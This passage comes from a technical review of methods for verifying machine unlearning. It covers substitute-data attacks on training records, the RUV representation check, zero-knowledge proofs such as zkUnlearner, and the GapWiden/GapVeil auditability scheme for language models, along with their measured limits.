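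The auditor also has to choose how much error to accept. Baluta and others argued for accepting none, since a computation with the same seeds, software and hardware should give identical results. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that it does on the original hardware with the right settings. On a different processor, the same settings gave errors of about 10⁻⁶ even when the developer was honest. An auditor who had measured noise of 10⁻⁸ on one machine and used that as the limit would reject an honest developer who had trained on another.

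Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically by measuring how much of the space of possible data points could serve as a substitute. A point counts if its gradient is within a tolerance t of the original's. Under mild conditions, the volume of such points shrinks at least as fast as

t^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the point hardly affects its gradient. If d is 12 and r is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces the bound by a factor of 100,000. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a random draw from ordinary data would almost never produce an adequate substitute. A dishonest developer would need unusual data points, which an auditor could look for by comparing the recorded batches with normal data.

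This result assumes that the data are spread out, with no single point having a substantial probability. Web collections often contain exact duplicates, and a duplicate is a perfect substitute that looks normal. Neither reply refutes the claim that weights fail to identify their training data, because substitutes can be rare and still exist. The replies do undermine the practical conclusion that training records are worthless as evidence. For small models, an auditor with complete records and knowledge of the hardware could detect the known kinds of substitution in most cases. Neither study tested a large language model, and the margin was smallest in low-precision training.

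### Checking representations inside the model

Most outsiders will never see training records, so the tests available to them tend to be based on outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can pass such tests without removing anything from the model's internal representations.

A proposed check called RUV compares how the original and unlearned models represent the same images. It measures which units respond to an image, how far the image's representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are still the same images, and how close it remains to other suitable images. RUV computes these four measures for the forget set and for a matched group of retained images. It accepts the claim of unlearning if the second-largest of the four differences between the groups is bigger than random regrouping would normally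 produce, so a single unusual measure is not enough.

In tests on three image datasets, RUV's mean accuracy, the share of cases in which it accepted a model after the provider had run an unlearning method, was 98.9% for requests to remove a whole class and 94.9% for requests to remove individual images. It also rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. In one experiment, omitting the comparison with retained images lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images, because ordinary changes to the model then looked like unlearning.

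RUV was much less reliable at detecting incomplete unlearning. When Zhou and colleagues retrained models after removing only three quarters of the images in a request, RUV still accepted 84% of the class requests and 65% of the requests for individual images. Their definition of accuracy also counts unlearning as successful if the provider ran a recognised method. RUV accepted 95% of the models that had unlearned individual CIFAR-10 images with SalUn. Yet Lee, Shin and colleagues' U-LiRA test was still right 81.6% of the time after SalUn. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the provider made a change aimed at the requested data, but weaker evidence that the data's influence is gone.

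The auditor needs both models, the forgotten images and some retained ones, and must run the models in software that exposes their representations. The provider does not have to share the weights, gradients or training records. Zhou and colleagues assume that this software outputs the representations accurately, and they leave open how to confirm that the provider uses the submitted model in its public service. They tested only image classifiers.

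### Proofs that the developer ran the procedure

Cryptography lets an auditor check the procedure without receiving the data or the model. The developer first commits to a dataset by publishing its hash, a short string computed from the data. Finding a different dataset with the same hash is practically impossible, so the developer can't change the data later undetected. A succinct proof then convinces the auditor that a specified computation, run on the committed data, produced the committed result.

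Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built a protocol for unlearning from these parts. The developer commits to the model, the list of training records, the list of deleted records and any stored information that the unlearning method needs. The protocol then works as follows:

1. When the developer adds data, a proof of training shows that the agreed training function produced the new model and that none of the added records is on the deleted list.
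2. When a user requests deletion, a proof of unlearning shows that the agreed unlearning function produced the updated model and that the record has moved from the training list to the deleted list.
3. The user receives a separate proof that her record is on the deleted list. Since the two lists can't overlap, the record is not in the current training data.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a linear regression model on 100 records with ten features each, then deleted ten records. Proving the training took four and a half minutes on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. A laptop could train the same model in well under a second. Proving the deletion took almost five minutes with retraining and 53 seconds with gradient ascent, and checking those proofs took 108 and 20 seconds, respectively. Proving the training alone took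 24 minutes for a neural network with four hidden units.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs for exact retraining. It adds a committed table of bits that switches each piece of data on or off, so the developer can prove a deletion without committing to a new dataset or revealing how much data people have asked to delete. For a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds. Checking the proof took 0.2 seconds, however many steps it covered. But proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 2,400 steps would take about 38 minutes. That network has 32 weights, while the smallest Llama-3 model in Yin and colleagues' experiment has about 30 million times as many.

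This kind of proof also doesn't rule out substitute data on its own, because a developer could correctly run the agreed computation on batches chosen to preserve the deleted example's effect. Wang and colleagues therefore require the developer to select training batches using random numbers that anyone can check. They also propose a proof that flags any retained example whose gradient is very close to the deleted one's. It is unclear what the developer should do with a flagged example. It may belong to someone who wants it to stay in the model, and if the developer had to remove it too, people could use deletion requests to sabotage a model.

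More fundamentally, a proof of execution covers only the computation, not whether the unlearning worked. Gradient ascent was the fastest method to prove in Eisenhofer and colleagues' experiment, but a valid proof would show only that the developer took the agreed ascent steps, not that those steps brought the model close to a retrained one, which they usually fail to do. Wang and colleagues leave approximate unlearning to future work, while *ZK-APEX* (2025) extends such proofs to it. Proofs are most useful for methods that have their own guarantee, such as exact retraining, where an auditor needs to establish only correct execution. Thudi and colleagues likewise argue that the mathematical guarantee of certified unlearning means little to a user unless someone verifies that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

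### Evidence that the provider computes

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a much cheaper form of evidence for language models. They define auditability as the provider's ability to show that unlearning affected the requested data differently from the rest. For each answer, the provider computes the gap

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p₀(token) − log p₁(token)],

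where p₀ is the probability in the original model and p₁ the probability in the unlearned one. If every token becomes ten times less likely, G is about 2.3. The auditability score is the AUC for separating forgotten answers from retained ones by their gaps.

None of the 11 unlearning methods tested did well on auditability, forgetting, retained knowledge and resistance to leakage all at once. Leakage here means that an outsider can tell from a model's unusual answers which data it has unlearned. A Llama-3 model with eight billion weights had an auditability score of only 0.62 after gradient ascent was used to make it forget 20 TOFU authors, probably because ascent had also damaged the retained answers.

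Their remedy has two stages. The first, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further until the average gap on forgotten answers reaches 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. This training keeps the gap on retained answers near zero. They use GapWiden only for methods with an auditability score below 0.95. The wider gap makes leakage worse, so the second stage, GapVeil, stops the unlearned model from answering users directly. The original model drafts each answer, and the system computes the draft's gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and has the original model try again without the rejected content words.

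The table shows the average scores of the 11 methods before and after this treatment. Higher is better in every row.

| Score | TOFU, 20 authors | MUSE, news | MUSE, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | 0.944 → 0.997 | 0.846 → 0.993 | 0.812 → 0.994 |
| Resistance to leakage | 0.753 → 0.993 | 0.769 → 0.833 | 0.843 → 0.902 |
| Forgetting | 0.904 → 0.927 | 0.575 → 0.887 | 0.760 → 0.917 |
| Retained knowledge | 0.631 → 0.955 | 0.569 → 0.380 | 0.420 → 0.400 |

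Retained knowledge fell sharply on the news articles. Tiwary and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap in names, wording and themes between the forgotten and retained articles, which led the filter to reject correct answers about retained material.

The auditability score is weak evidence for a user. The provider computes it, and checking it requires both the original and the unlearned model. It also measures how far the answers on forgotten data moved from the original model's answers, not how close they came to a retrained model's. GapWiden trains on the same quantity the audit measures, so a high score afterwards mainly shows that this training worked.

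The system that answers users still generates its text with the original model, whose weights have not changed since before the request. The filter suppresses the forgotten information without removing it, so the system does not meet the formal definition of unlearning. Tiwary and colleagues assume that the weights stay secret, and warn that anyone who obtained them might extract exactly the data that people had asked the provider to delete. They therefore advise against using the method for models with publicly available weights.
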